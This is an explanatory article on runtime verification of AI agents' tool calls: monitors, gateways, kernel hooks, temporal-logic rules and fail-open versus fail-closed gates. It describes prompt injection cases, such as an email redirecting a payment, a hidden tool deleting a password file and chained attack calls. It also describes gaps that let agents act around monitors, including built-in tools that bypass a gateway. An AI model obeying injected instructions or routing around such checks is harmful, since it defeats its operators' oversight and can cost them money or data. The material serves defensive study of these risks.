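# Runtime verification of AI agents' actions, and how it relates to model security and written policy

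## Three ways to assure what an AI agent does

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools over several steps. It may read a mailbox, move money or edit a shared document, and some of these actions can't be undone. Runtime verification means checking one of the agent's actual runs against a stated rule, during the run or afterwards from the records. Two other kinds of work give people grounds for trusting an agent. Model security protects the model's weights, training and supply chain, and makes the model resist hostile input. Policy documentation consists of the written rules, model documentation, procedures and legal filings that state how the agent should behave and who oversees it.

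Runtime verification concerns a run, model security concerns a model, and written policy concerns a text, so someone can have good evidence about one of these and know nothing about the others.

### An agent pays an invoice

Suppose a company asks its agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The model only produces text, so it writes a tool call, which is one request to outside software with its arguments, in this case an account number and an amount. A separate program, the harness, reads the call, sends the request to the bank and returns the bank's reply to the model as text. The model continues writing calls this way until it reports that it has finished. The money moves in the bank's systems, outside both the model and the harness.

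Definitions of the harness vary a little. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires four things: a loop of reasoning, acting and observing; an interface to tools; some management of what text reaches the model; and control mechanisms such as limits and checks. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* also includes the model's standing instructions, such as telling an expense-filing agent never to submit an expense without the user's confirmation. Such instructions differ from controls in code because they depend on the model following them, whereas code that withholds the request until a person clicks "approve" works whatever the model writes, provided the request cannot be sent another way. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) treats the harness as a layer of both governance and engineering, which is reasonable because the harness sets the agent's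 permissions and usually writes the log.

A trace is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and results from one run. A monitor is a program that reads the trace and returns a verdict on a rule. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives its monitors only the trace, not the model's internal reasoning. It describes two runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that comes with recordings of agents under attack. In both runs the agent makes the same three calls, which read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the legitimate run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, the lookup returns the supplier's account number from earlier dealings, and the money goes to that account. In the attacked run, the inbox holds a message telling the agent to "pay the March difference", the lookup returns the same history, and the money goes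 to an account number that appears only in the email. The last call alone doesn't show which run was attacked, because in both runs it is a transfer with an account number and an amount.

The attack is a prompt injection, in which someone tries to redirect the agent by hiding instructions in content it will read. It can work because the user's request and the email's contents both reach the model as text, and the model has to sort out which parts to obey. Each tool call that follows may look ordinary.

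### Three questions about the payment

One can ask whether the model was hard to mislead, whether the company had a written rule for such payments, and whether this payment complied with the rule.

Model security concerns how easily an attacker can mislead the model, and much of the evidence consists of attack success rates. In the AgentDojo recordings of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, running without any defence, Kekatos and colleagues counted 1,931 successful attacks in 6,680 attacked runs, or 28.9%. A current model may do much better. But even if only 0.1% of attacks succeeded, a company with thousands of invoices could not be sure whether a particular email had misled the model. A model that resisted every injection could still pay an invoice twice, or skip an approval that nobody had told it about. Anthropic warns that attackers can also exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured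 harness, a tool with too many permissions or an exposed environment.

Policy documents establish whether a rule existed. For example, a company's payment procedure might allow the agent to pay existing suppliers but require the finance manager's approval for any new payee. This rule defines a violation and identifies whom to ask about it. It doesn't show whether any given payment complied, since an attacker could collect the money while the procedure was in force and every filing was in order. The rule may also be ambiguous, because an "existing" supplier could be one whose name is in the address book or one whose exact account number has received money before. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, distinguishes a property, which is a set of traces, from a specification, which is the text describing that set, and notes that a specification in English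 can leave it unclear which property its author meant.

Runtime verification checks the payment itself. Kekatos and colleagues wrote one interpretation of the payee rule in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Under this interpretation, the agent may transfer money only to a payee that has already appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. A monitor for this rule passes the legitimate run and flags the attacked one.

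The monitor has no information about why the model made a transfer, and a pass on one run doesn't guarantee a pass on the next. Flaws in the rule can also make the verdict wrong. On GPT-4o's banking runs, the payee rule flagged 403 of 576 successful attacks. In the other 173, the monitor detected no transfer to an unfamiliar account. The rule also flagged 6 of the 25 harmless runs, because honest users sometimes pay new accounts too.

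### Rules that a monitor can decide

The payee rule is a structural policy, meaning that recorded fields are enough to decide it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives such rules three possible outcomes: comply, violate, or undecidable from the record. A rule is undecidable when the record lacks a field that the rule depends on. If the harness logged "payment sent" without the account number, nobody could apply the payee rule to that log. The field must also come from a trustworthy source. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026), which presents a system for connecting monitors to agents, notes that a model's claim that an action has been approved is not evidence of approval.

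A semantic policy depends on meaning, as in "disclose nothing that identifies a patient". Structural monitors do poorly on such policies. Kekatos and colleagues tested five general-purpose structural rules on R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe. The rules flagged 71 of the 301 unsafe records and 44 of the 270 safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved leaks of private information, misinformation or bad advice, none of which shows in the structure of a trace. To check a semantic policy, a person or another model has to read the text and judge it, and the verdict is only as reliable as that judge. When an operator reports "monitoring the agent against policy", it is worth finding out whether the verdicts are computed from structural rules or are a judge's opinion.

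### The strict and the loose sense of the term

In computer science, runtime verification has a fairly narrow meaning. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it as the study and use of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. If w is the recorded execution and ⟦φ⟧ is the set of executions that satisfy the property φ, the monitor checks whether w ∈ ⟦φ⟧, either online, as events arrive, or offline, from a recording. In both cases the monitor only produces a verdict, and a violation does not by itself change what the program does next.

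A monitor needs a third verdict besides "true" and "false". When the agent has read its inbox and paid nobody, it has not broken the payee rule but still might, so "true" would be premature. Leucker and Schallhart therefore add "inconclusive". Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, adds that this verdict is also needed because a monitor typically observes only part of what the system does.

Bartocci and colleagues report that some specialists take "monitoring" to imply interaction with the system and "verification" to be passive, while others disagree. In AI governance, "runtime verification" is used more broadly to include live monitoring, keeping logs and proving to outsiders what ran. This broader usage does little harm as long as someone can still say which property the monitor checked and on which trace.

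Testing and proof both come before deployment. A tester runs the system on selected inputs and compares the output with what it should be. Proof tries to cover every possible run, either by theorem proving or by model checking, which automatically searches all the states that a model of the system can reach. Runtime verification checks only the runs that happen, so it covers less than proof, but it checks the actual software on actual inputs and needs no model of the system. It also generally takes less computation to decide whether one trace belongs to a set than whether all of a system's traces do. Leucker and Schallhart recommend runtime verification for code whose inner workings are unavailable, for environments that nobody can describe in advance and for systems whose behaviour changes over time. They had library code and self-adapting software in mind, but their description fits a language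 model that reads strangers' email at least as well.

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plan over a whole task. They consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, with guarantees that cover single steps or short stretches of a run. But the evidence is thin, and they gave seven of the literature's nine principal claims the lowest available grade of certainty.

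### Where the method came from

Runtime verification grew out of software engineering in the late 1990s. In *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework*, Kannan, Kim and colleagues recall that they began their project, which ran from 1997 to 2002, because static verification, the analysis of a program without running it, was difficult for safety and security properties, while runtime monitoring looked practical but had no formal framework. In an early paper from the project, *A Monitoring and Checking Framework for Run-time Correctness Assurance*, Lee, Ben-Abdallah and colleagues argued for monitors because a formally verified design does not guarantee a correct implementation. The project's tool, Java-MaC, inserted probes into compiled Java programs and sent the resulting events to a separate checker. The team presented it in 2001 at the first Runtime Verification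 workshop, which gave the field its name and became a yearly conference in 2010. Later the team added "steering", which let the monitor change the state of the running program or start a recovery routine, because a human operator may respond to an alarm too slowly.

### Observing, enforcing, recording and proving

Steering already goes beyond detection, and work on agents adds more functions. Product descriptions and policy papers tend to treat four of these functions as one.

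Observing means getting events from the run to a monitor, which doesn't give the monitor any power over the payment. Under Ferrando's distinction, the monitor has that power only if the software holds the operation while the monitor decides. A notice that reaches the monitor before the money moves is still only an observation if the payment doesn't have to wait for an answer.

Enforcing means acting on the verdict before the action takes effect, by blocking the payment, replacing it or holding it for approval. This requires a decision point, where the pending payment waits until the monitor reaches a verdict. Enforcement must also distinguish attempts from effects, because a blocked payment was attempted but had no effect. Ferrando describes what happens when a designer overlooks this distinction. The monitor enters a permanent state of violation at the first unapproved request, and because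 the system blocks payments whenever the monitor is in that state, it refuses all later payments, including those with proper approval. A company may want to stop everything after an attack, but doing so doesn't show that the later payments were unsafe. A recoverable gate checks whether the current request is permissible given what has actually happened, and the log keeps the failed attempt.

Recording means keeping the trace in a form someone can use later. A system that enforces policy well may still keep poor records. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second try. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent had no trouble with the policy or found a way around it.

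Proving means convincing someone outside the company that the record is true and that the program it describes is the one that ran. A log alone is not enough, because the company being checked usually controls the harness that wrote it. Cryptographic methods such as hash chains can expose later changes to an entry, but they cannot fill in entries the harness never wrote.

Recording and proving are meant to achieve what Nian and colleagues call accountability, meaning that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and, if it did not, who was responsible. They call a system auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. An auditor can sometimes infer later which component produced a piece of text, but cannot recover a field that nobody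 recorded. The company therefore has to decide where to watch its agent's payments, and where to hold them, before it has any reason to suspect one.

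## Where an agent's actions can be observed and stopped

When an agent pays an invoice, the request goes from the harness through a tool server and the operating system to the bank, usually with a credential that an authorization server issued beforehand. The company could put a monitor at any of these places, but each would give it different information, only some would let it hold the payment, and none would let it see every action.

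### Five places along the path of a tool call

The nearest place to observe and stop an agent's actions is the harness. Most agent frameworks let a developer register a callback, a piece of code that the harness runs at set moments, such as just before a tool call. The callback receives the tool's name and arguments. Anthropic calls these callbacks hooks in its coding agent, Claude Code. A "PreToolUse" hook runs while the call waits and can deny it. A "PostToolUse" hook runs after the tool has finished, so it can't prevent the call.

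Callbacks cover only what the framework's developers routed through them. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, has checks that run before and after a tool call, but according to OpenAI's *Guardrails* page they apply only to functions the developer has defined as tools. They don't apply to tools that OpenAI hosts, or to the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and patching files. A callback also doesn't show what a tool does after it starts. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single shell command can escape monitoring inside the framework by starting other programs.

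A company can also put a gateway between the harness and the tools. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools, so one gateway can serve agents built on different frameworks. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a gateway that identifies the agent, user and tool to a policy engine and sends it the call's arguments for a decision. *Mandato* (2026) describes a proxy that can hold a call until a person approves it. The tool servers behind the proxy accept connections only from it, so the agent cannot bypass it to reach them. But the harness's built-in tools don't use MCP, so calls to them don't pass through the gateway.

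A tool's name and arguments also don't reveal everything the tool will do. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that tools don't declare their side effects, and proposes that the platform classify each call as reversible, compensable or irreversible and require higher authority for irreversible ones. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) tested an attack that exploits this gap by giving a coding agent a tool called validate_patch, which checked patches as advertised but also silently deleted a system file of group passwords. Both the call and its output looked normal, so the trace contained no sign of the deletion.

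The deletion does show up in the operating system as a system call, a program's request to the kernel to open a file, start a program or use the network. Zheng and colleagues' AgentSight records system calls along with the agent's traffic to its model, and links the two by timing, matching arguments and which program started which. It slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average. In one test, a hidden prompt led an agent to send a password file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the whole chain of events but didn't stop the file from being sent, because it only observes.

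Joos and Pradel's system, AgentBouncer, holds system calls before the kernel executes them. In the validate_patch attack, an older system called AgentSentinel correctly flagged the deletion and killed the process, but the file was already gone. AgentBouncer refused the deletion and let the rest of the tool's work continue, and the agent finished its task. Across 340 attacks on coding agents, AgentBouncer cut the attacks' success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. It added 47 seconds to a harmless task. AgentBouncer decides common cases with fixed rules and stored decisions and uses a language model to judge the others, so some of the remaining successful attacks may involve actions that it held in time but wrongly allowed.

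A monitor in the kernel can't read a payment's account number or amount, because the kernel handles only encrypted traffic to the bank. A system at this level therefore needs a network proxy as well. The monitor also can't observe what tools do on another company's servers, because those actions don't pass through the local kernel.

The authorization server issues grants, which are permissions stating who may do what. The harness usually receives a grant as a token and attaches it to later requests. The server can refuse to issue a token, and its records show who requested which permissions. It usually is not involved when the harness uses the token, so a grant to "make payments" allows payments to the attacker's account as well as the supplier's. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. It also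 reports that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys. An agent with such a key can call the service without requesting a grant.

The last place to stop an action is the receiving service, here the bank. Every payment request has to reach the bank, whatever its route, and the bank can refuse it. The bank's records also provide a second account of what the agent did. But the bank normally has no access to the email that prompted the payment or to the company's approval. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes supplying some of this context by giving each tool server the user's signed description of the task. The server then checks incoming calls against that description. Servers can adopt this scheme one at a time, but those that haven't adopted it don't make the check.

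### Authorization on a separate machine

A grant that covers a whole session is too coarse for the payee rule, and a check inside the harness runs on the same machine as the agent it is supposed to restrain. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) addresses both problems with a gateway that allows or blocks each tool call and runs on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. Users sign their messages with a secret key, and the gateway ties every tool call to the latest message it has verified, so an email claiming that the owner has approved something carries no authority. The gateway then checks whether the user's role permits the tool, whether the arguments (file paths, web addresses, recipients) are acceptable, and whether the call exceeds a rate limit.

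Kodathala ran 15 models through eight attack scenarios. The models that completed all eight refused between 38% and 100% of them. With the gateway in place, no attack reached a tool, but Kodathala acknowledges that the policy denied the caller the tools the attacks needed. A comparison on nine reconstructed incidents is more informative. The full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked arguments without verifying the user blocked four. In the other five, the attacker posed as the owner and used tools that the owner was allowed to use.

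Signatures don't help with the forged invoice, because the injected instruction acts under the genuine user's authority. Only the argument rules can stop that payment. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, a list of permitted payees blocked all seven attacker-directed calls that two 2026 models made. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced success on harmless tasks from 100% to 80%. No attack had succeeded against either model without the gateway, so that reduction is hard to justify there.

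It is also easy to leave a way around the gateway by accident. When Kodathala left two agent runtimes' own shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those tools to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway. He suggests checking the configuration for overlapping tools, putting the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway, and storing passwords and API keys on the gateway, which adds them only to calls it has authorized. Storing credentials on the gateway is the strongest of these measures, because an action that bypasses the gateway then lacks the credential it needs.

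### How AgenticRV connects monitors to an agent

A company may want several monitors at several of these places. Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, separates the monitors from the code that collects events. His main example is an agent that responds to computer incidents by collecting diagnostics, saving a checkpoint, applying a repair and sending a report outside the company. One monitor requires a recent approval and a recent checkpoint before the repair. Another examines where the report is going and what it contains. A single operation passes through the system as follows:

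1. An adapter, written for one framework or protocol, detects the operation. If the adapter can hold operations at that point, it holds this one.
2. The adapter produces a canonical event, a record in a common format with an identifier, a source, a kind, a timestamp and data such as the arguments.
3. A projection selects the fields that a given monitor may receive, and an abstraction converts them into that monitor's input. The approval monitor gets true-or-false values, and the report monitor gets the destination and the text.
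4. Each monitor returns a verdict in its own vocabulary, which the system translates into permit, reject, inconclusive or error.
5. A decision policy combines the verdicts and picks a reaction that the adapter supports, such as allow or block. The adapter carries it out and records the outcome as another event.

Ferrando uses the term "decision event" only for operations that the adapter holds while the monitors respond, and calls all other events observations. Developers can configure the MCP adapter to hold operations or only observe them. The adapter for LangGraph, a framework that arranges an agent's work as a graph of steps, can hold tool calls that a developer has wrapped, but it can only observe the model's output and the agent's route through the graph.

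In a test with 6 unsafe and 28 safe requests, each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through. Together they blocked all six and none of the safe ones. The test shows that two quite different monitors can control one workflow, but because Ferrando scripted the requests himself, it doesn't measure how often the monitors would make mistakes with agents that choose their own actions.

### When a monitor has enough information

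A projection discards data, often for good reasons such as privacy, and it can discard too much. Ferrando gives an exact condition for when it hasn't. Let τ and τ′ be any two histories that could occur, obs(τ) the part of τ that reaches the monitor, and b(τ) the correct answer to the question that the rule poses. The observation is sufficient if, for every such pair,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⇒ b(τ) = b(τ′).

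The condition requires that any two histories that look the same to the monitor have the same correct answer. Each possible view then has one correct answer, which an exact monitor could in principle return. If even one pair of histories violates the condition, no monitor can be right about both.

Suppose someone removes the recipient's account number from transfer events before they reach the payee monitor. The monitor then receives the same sequence from the legitimate and the attacked AgentDojo runs, "inbox read, transactions looked up, money sent", although the first run complies with the rule and the second violates it. It must therefore allow or refuse both. The designer could fix this without restoring the account number by having trusted code add a field that records whether the recipient appeared in earlier transactions.

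A protocol's format can cause the same problem. The version of Model Context Protocol (2026) released on July 28 puts the tool's name in an HTTP header, so that gateways can authorize calls without opening the request body. The arguments stay in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers can enforce "this agent may not make payments" but not the payee rule.

Rules about approval also need a field that identifies the task. Ferrando tested a case in which a person approved a report on incident A and the agent then tried to send one on incident B. The system blocked the report when the event included the incident's identifier, but sent it when the identifier was missing, because the approval then appeared to cover it. Removing whole events can cause a similar error. If a rule requires approval within the last six steps and the projection drops the diagnostic steps, an old approval looks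 recent.

### Attempts and effects

Ferrando also formally defines the recoverable gate, which checks each request against what has actually happened. He writes u for the sequence of completed effects, x for the pending one and L for the set of safe sequences. The gate checks whether ux ∈ L, that is, whether the sequence would still be safe with x added. Refused attempts don't enter u. Resetting the monitor after every refusal could also let later payments through, but it can erase an approval or a revocation that a later decision depends on.

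Requests and effects don't always match one to one. The call to validate_patch had two effects, and AgentBouncer stopped one of them. A harness may also send the same payment request twice because it lost the connection before the first reply arrived. The US National Security Agency's guidance document *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that MCP does not itself enforce idempotency, the property that repeating a request has no further effect, so the bank might pay twice. Since the July release, a tool server that requires confirmation can reply that it needs more input, and the client then retries the original call with that input attached. If the call is a payment, a log of requests would show two calls for one payment. A monitor that limits the number of payments therefore needs the bank's confirmations, or an identifier that stays the same when the harness retries.

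### When blocking prevents every violation

Ferrando proves that every sequence of completed effects belongs to L, provided that four assumptions hold:

- Every effect passes through a place where a gate can hold it.
- Decisions and effects happen one at a time, so the gate checks the pending action against what has actually been completed.
- A mandatory gate, whose answer the action must wait for, rejects every action that would make the sequence unsafe.
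- A rejection, or a failure of the gate, stops the action, and the adapter carries out the block correctly.

The proof is by induction on the completed effects. At the start there are none, and L contains the empty sequence. Suppose the sequence u is safe and the agent attempts x. If the gate blocks x, u is unchanged. If the gate releases x, ux must be in L, because otherwise the gate would have rejected x and the rejection would have stopped it. The sequence remains safe in both cases. The proof is short because the assumptions are strong, and each of them can fail in practice.

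The assumption that every effect passes through a gate fails when some calls are unwrapped, as with Kodathala's built-in tools. Even people who build such systems can miscount the paths. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system for agents, withdraws an earlier claim of "123 paths, 100% mediated". A new count found 59 paths from an agent to the system, 43 of which went through a mediation mechanism.

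When an agent takes several actions at once, the history that the gate checks can be incomplete. Suppose the company limits its agent to $1,000 of payments a day, and the agent submits two payments of $600 at the same moment. If the gate checks both before either completes, each is within the limit and both go out. To prevent this, the gate has to complete one payment before checking the other, or count the first $600 against the limit as soon as it approves it.

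A similar race occurs when an agent checks something, the world changes, and the agent then acts on the old information. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reduces this risk by merging a checking tool and an acting tool into one operation, which removes the gap between the two calls. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that this technique, combined with rewritten prompts and monitoring for risky pairs of calls, lowered the share of runs with such flaws only from 12% to 8%. Circumstances can also change while a payment waits a day for a manager's approval, so the gate should check the payment again before releasing it.

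A check can reliably block an action only if the action waits for the result. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, checks on the user's input run in parallel with the model by default, and OpenAI warns that the agent may already have run tools before a check triggers. Developers can make the model wait for these checks, but this slows the response.

### When the check itself fails

Monitors crash, time out and lose their connections. When that happens, a fail-open gate lets the action proceed and a fail-closed gate stops it. Ferrando's theorem requires the gate to fail closed, but several common tools fail open unless a developer changes a setting.

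In Claude Code, if a PreToolUse hook's script is missing, crashes or runs past its time limit, the tool call normally continues through the usual permission process. A script that exits with code 1, the conventional Unix exit code for failure, doesn't block the call either, because blocking requires code 2. In recent versions, a developer can set the "onFailure" option to "block". In Anthropic's Agent SDK, by contrast, a callback that exceeds its time limit does block the call.

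LangChain, another widely used framework, has a setting that determines whether an exception in a callback raises an error. LangChain's *raise_error* page gives the default as false, so a developer who wants a crashing callback to halt the agent has to change it. OpenAI's Guardrails library, as documented in late 2025, by default reports a check that could not run as "not triggered", and the agent continues. OpenAI calls this default "fail-safe", which a buyer could easily misread, and the stricter alternative "fail-secure".

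OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends that sensitive cybersecurity work fail closed when a review times out. It also advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect, since checks on an agent's input and output don't run for every agent in a chain. OpenAI's SDK can pause a run for human approval before a tool executes, but in OpenAI's example the developer has to request this for that tool. MCP leaves even more to deployers. The NSA notes that authorization is optional in the protocol, that some implementations have no way to codify approvals, and that many keep little or no audit log.

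Failing closed means that a fault in the monitor interrupts the agent's work. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the gateway even denies an action whenever it can't reach its evidence store. That seems right for payments but excessive for looking up a train time, so a company might choose differently for different tools. The choice also matters more for slow monitors. Kodathala's gateway evaluates fixed rules in at most 0.03 milliseconds, whereas a monitor that calls a language model may take seconds and is much more likely to time out.

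Operators can test whether Claude Code blocks a command when a hook fails. Anthropic suggests pointing a hook at a script that doesn't exist and asking Claude to run a harmless command, such as listing a directory. Claude Code refuses the command if "onFailure" is set to "block"; otherwise, the command normally runs.

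## Checking a sequence of actions against a formal rule

A gate that holds every payment and fails closed still needs a rule to apply. The easiest rules to write concern only the pending call, such as refusing any transfer above a set amount or asking the user before any deletion. According to Kekatos and colleagues, most rule-based defences for agents, including AgentSpec, mainly check the pending call, though some also store a flag from earlier in the session. Rules about a single call are useful and take little computation to check. But the call doesn't show where a transfer's account number came from or whether anyone approved a deletion, and the action may be harmful for either reason.

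Attackers can chain together calls that look harmless one at a time but do damage in combination. STAC is a benchmark of 483 recorded attacks of this kind, which succeed more than 90% of the time.

The history of an agent's actions can matter even when nobody is attacking. *AgentLTL* (2026) shows two runs in which an agent gives the same correct answer to a question about a body of code. In one run the agent retrieved the relevant code first, and in the other it made no retrieval calls. Someone who checks only the answers will pass both runs, so a company that wants its agent to retrieve the code before answering needs a rule about the trace.

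Some rules about past actions need little memory to check. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gives the example of a program that may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only one bit of memory, because it has two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in "no file read", where it allows sends, and the first read moves it permanently to "file read", where it rejects them. The payee rule needs more memory, because the monitor has to remember which accounts have appeared so far.

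### Temporal logic

A programmer could write each of these rules as ordinary code with its own flags and lists. Temporal logic is a notation for stating the rule itself, so that one general-purpose program can do the bookkeeping for all of them. The standard version is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977. An LTL formula is true or false at a given position in a trace, and it combines statements about single events with a few operators:

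- X p ("next"): p holds at the next position.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later position.
- G p, also written □p ("always"): p holds now and at every later position.
- p U q ("until"): q holds now or later, and p holds at every position before that.
- ◆p ("once"): p holds now or held at some earlier position. This operator comes from versions of the logic that can also refer to the past.

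Many practical rules follow one of a few patterns. *VIGIL* (2026), which describes a system for enforcing rules on agents, uses precedence (an approval comes before the payment), response (a receipt follows the payment) and absence (the agent never deletes a backup).

Plain LTL cannot express "the same account" or "within 30 days". Metric first-order temporal logic adds both. "First-order" means that a formula can refer to every payee p or every file f, and "metric" means that its operators can have time limits. The monitor that Kekatos and colleagues used, MonPoly, checks logs against formulas in this logic. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) illustrates it with an anti-fraud rule that no user may withdraw more than $10,000 in total over 30 days. In the paper's example log, Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and $6,000 on day 30, and MonPoly reports her name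 and the total of $12,000 on day 30. Charlie withdraws $2,000 on day 20 and $9,000 on day 60. MonPoly does not report him, because the two withdrawals total $11,000 but are 40 days apart.

The user gives MonPoly a negated version of the rule, which describes a violation. MonPoly outputs every combination of values that fits the formula, and infinitely many combinations of users and totals would fit "has not exceeded the limit". The negated rule fits only users who exceeded the limit, so the output also identifies them.

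### Which rules a monitor can enforce

The payee rule is a safety property, which means roughly that it forbids some "bad thing" from ever happening. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this exact. Let P be the set of executions that satisfy the rule, σ any execution, and σᵢ its first i steps. P is a safety property if, for every σ,

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ P.

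In words, every execution that breaks the rule does so at some identifiable point, after which nothing can repair it. Once an agent has paid a stranger's account, no later action makes that run compliant with the payee rule. (A refund may repair the company's finances, but the forbidden transfer still happened.)

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, as in "the agent eventually pays every approved invoice". No partial execution can break such a rule, because the agent might still pay. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "p until q" combines "p never fails before q has happened" with "q eventually happens".

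Schneider shows that a monitor that watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties. The monitor can't let a forbidden partial run through on the chance that a later step will put things right, because the program could halt before taking that step. Any rejection must also come after a finite number of steps. So a gate can stop an agent from paying an invoice twice, but it can't make the agent pay it at all. A monitor that can also insert actions can enforce some additional rules.

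A gate that only blocks actions cannot enforce every safety property. "The agent pays each approved invoice within 30 days" is a safety property, since a missed deadline is identifiable and final, but blocking the agent's actions does not keep the deadline from passing. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can still report a missed deadline, and a warning beforehand may give someone time to act.

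A single trace also doesn't contain enough information to check confidentiality, because whether a message leaks a secret depends partly on what the agent would have sent if the secret had been different. Schneider concludes that no monitor of this kind can exactly enforce the rule "no information flows from x to y". Such a monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as "send nothing after reading the file", but this also blocks messages that would have revealed nothing.

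### True, false and inconclusive

A monitor for a running agent has only the beginning of a trace. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, make the three verdicts exact by considering every way the trace could continue. For a finite trace u and a rule φ, the verdict is:

- true, if every continuation of u satisfies φ;
- false, if no continuation of u satisfies φ;
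- inconclusive, otherwise.

One example is a rule that a program must not start a thread, a parallel line of execution, until it has finished initialising. Until either event occurs, the verdict is inconclusive. If a thread starts first, the verdict is permanently false. If initialisation finishes first, the verdict is permanently true, and the monitor can be switched off. A rule that an agent must not make a transfer until its user has logged in would work the same way.

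The payee rule applies throughout the run, so its monitor can never return "true" while the agent is working. At most, it can show that the agent hasn't broken the rule yet. Once the run has ended, there are no continuations left to consider, so checking whether the finished trace satisfies the rule gives a definite answer. Dantas and colleagues use this check to define safety for an agent's plan.

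For some rules, the verdict is always inconclusive. No finite trace can settle "every request eventually gets an answer", because an unanswered request may still get an answer and a later request may not. Bauer and colleagues found that the monitors for 44 of the 97 formulas in a standard collection of specifications could only return "inconclusive". The usual remedy is a deadline. If every request must get an answer within two days, a monitor can return "false" once a request has gone unanswered for longer than that. MonPoly rejects any formula containing an "eventually" without a time limit.

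### The payee rule applied to two runs

The payee rule for the two AgentDojo banking runs can be written as

□ ∀p. (transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p)).

The formula means that whenever the agent transfers money to an account p, p must have been a known payee by then. Known payees come from the account data, so an account number in the body of an email doesn't count. Kekatos and colleagues give MonPoly the formula for a violation, transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆known_payee(p), which describes a transfer to an account that has never been a known payee.

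A monitor can check the rule by keeping only a list of known accounts, which starts empty. Let S be the supplier's account and A the attacker's.

| Event | Legitimate run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the inbox | List stays empty; inconclusive | List stays empty, although the email contains A; inconclusive |
| Agent looks up past transactions | S joins the list; inconclusive | S joins the list; inconclusive |
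| Agent sends money | Payee is S, which is on the list; inconclusive | Payee is A, which is not on the list; false |
| Run ends | The run complied | The run broke the rule |

If a gate performs this check before the request goes to the bank, it can refuse the transfer to A and, like Ferrando's recoverable gate, still approve a later payment to S. The check can use only earlier events and the arguments of the pending call, because the call has no result until it runs. Rules in Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), can likewise refer to tool outputs only from past steps.

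The rule is narrower than "pay only honest invoices". It ignores the amount, so an attacker could still trick the agent into overpaying the real supplier. It can also raise false alarms. The list starts empty in every run, so an agent that pays a regular supplier without first looking up past transactions will set off the monitor.

### Replaying the recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues used the recordings already included in AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge instead of running agents themselves. They converted each recording into a stream of events and checked the stream offline. Because every monitor configuration is tested on the same behaviour, the results can be compared directly, but the design can't show how an agent would have reacted to a refusal.

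They started with five general rules of the form □∀a. (risky(a) → ◆approved(a)), meaning that a risky action needs an earlier approval. The five rules cover:

- destructive actions, such as deleting or cancelling;
- removing protections, such as disabling or unlocking something;
- financial commitments;
- sending or sharing data outside;
- operating or reconfiguring devices and systems.

A script assigns tools to these classes by keywords in their names. In one STAC chain, an agent searches a database, reads from it, calls a tool named confirm_for_deletion and then deletes a record. The script drops the two read-only calls and passes on "approval, destructive action", which satisfies the rule. In another chain, the only relevant event is an export with no approval before it, and MonPoly reports a violation.

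The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the STAC chains, but only 23.6% of the unsafe R-Judge records. A monitor's benign firing rate is the share of harmless runs on which it raises an alarm. On AgentDojo, this rate was 29.3%, with a wide 95% confidence interval (22.0% to 37.8%) because there were only 123 harmless runs.

The 70.1% is weaker evidence for temporal logic than it looks, because AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals. The condition "◆approved(a)" is therefore never true, and the rules flag every risky action they recognise. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a list of keywords would give the same verdicts. The results by task type fit this explanation. In banking, where both attackers and honest users move money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 19 of 24 harmless runs. In travel booking, they flagged 16.5% of successful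 attacks and 11.1% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking actions.

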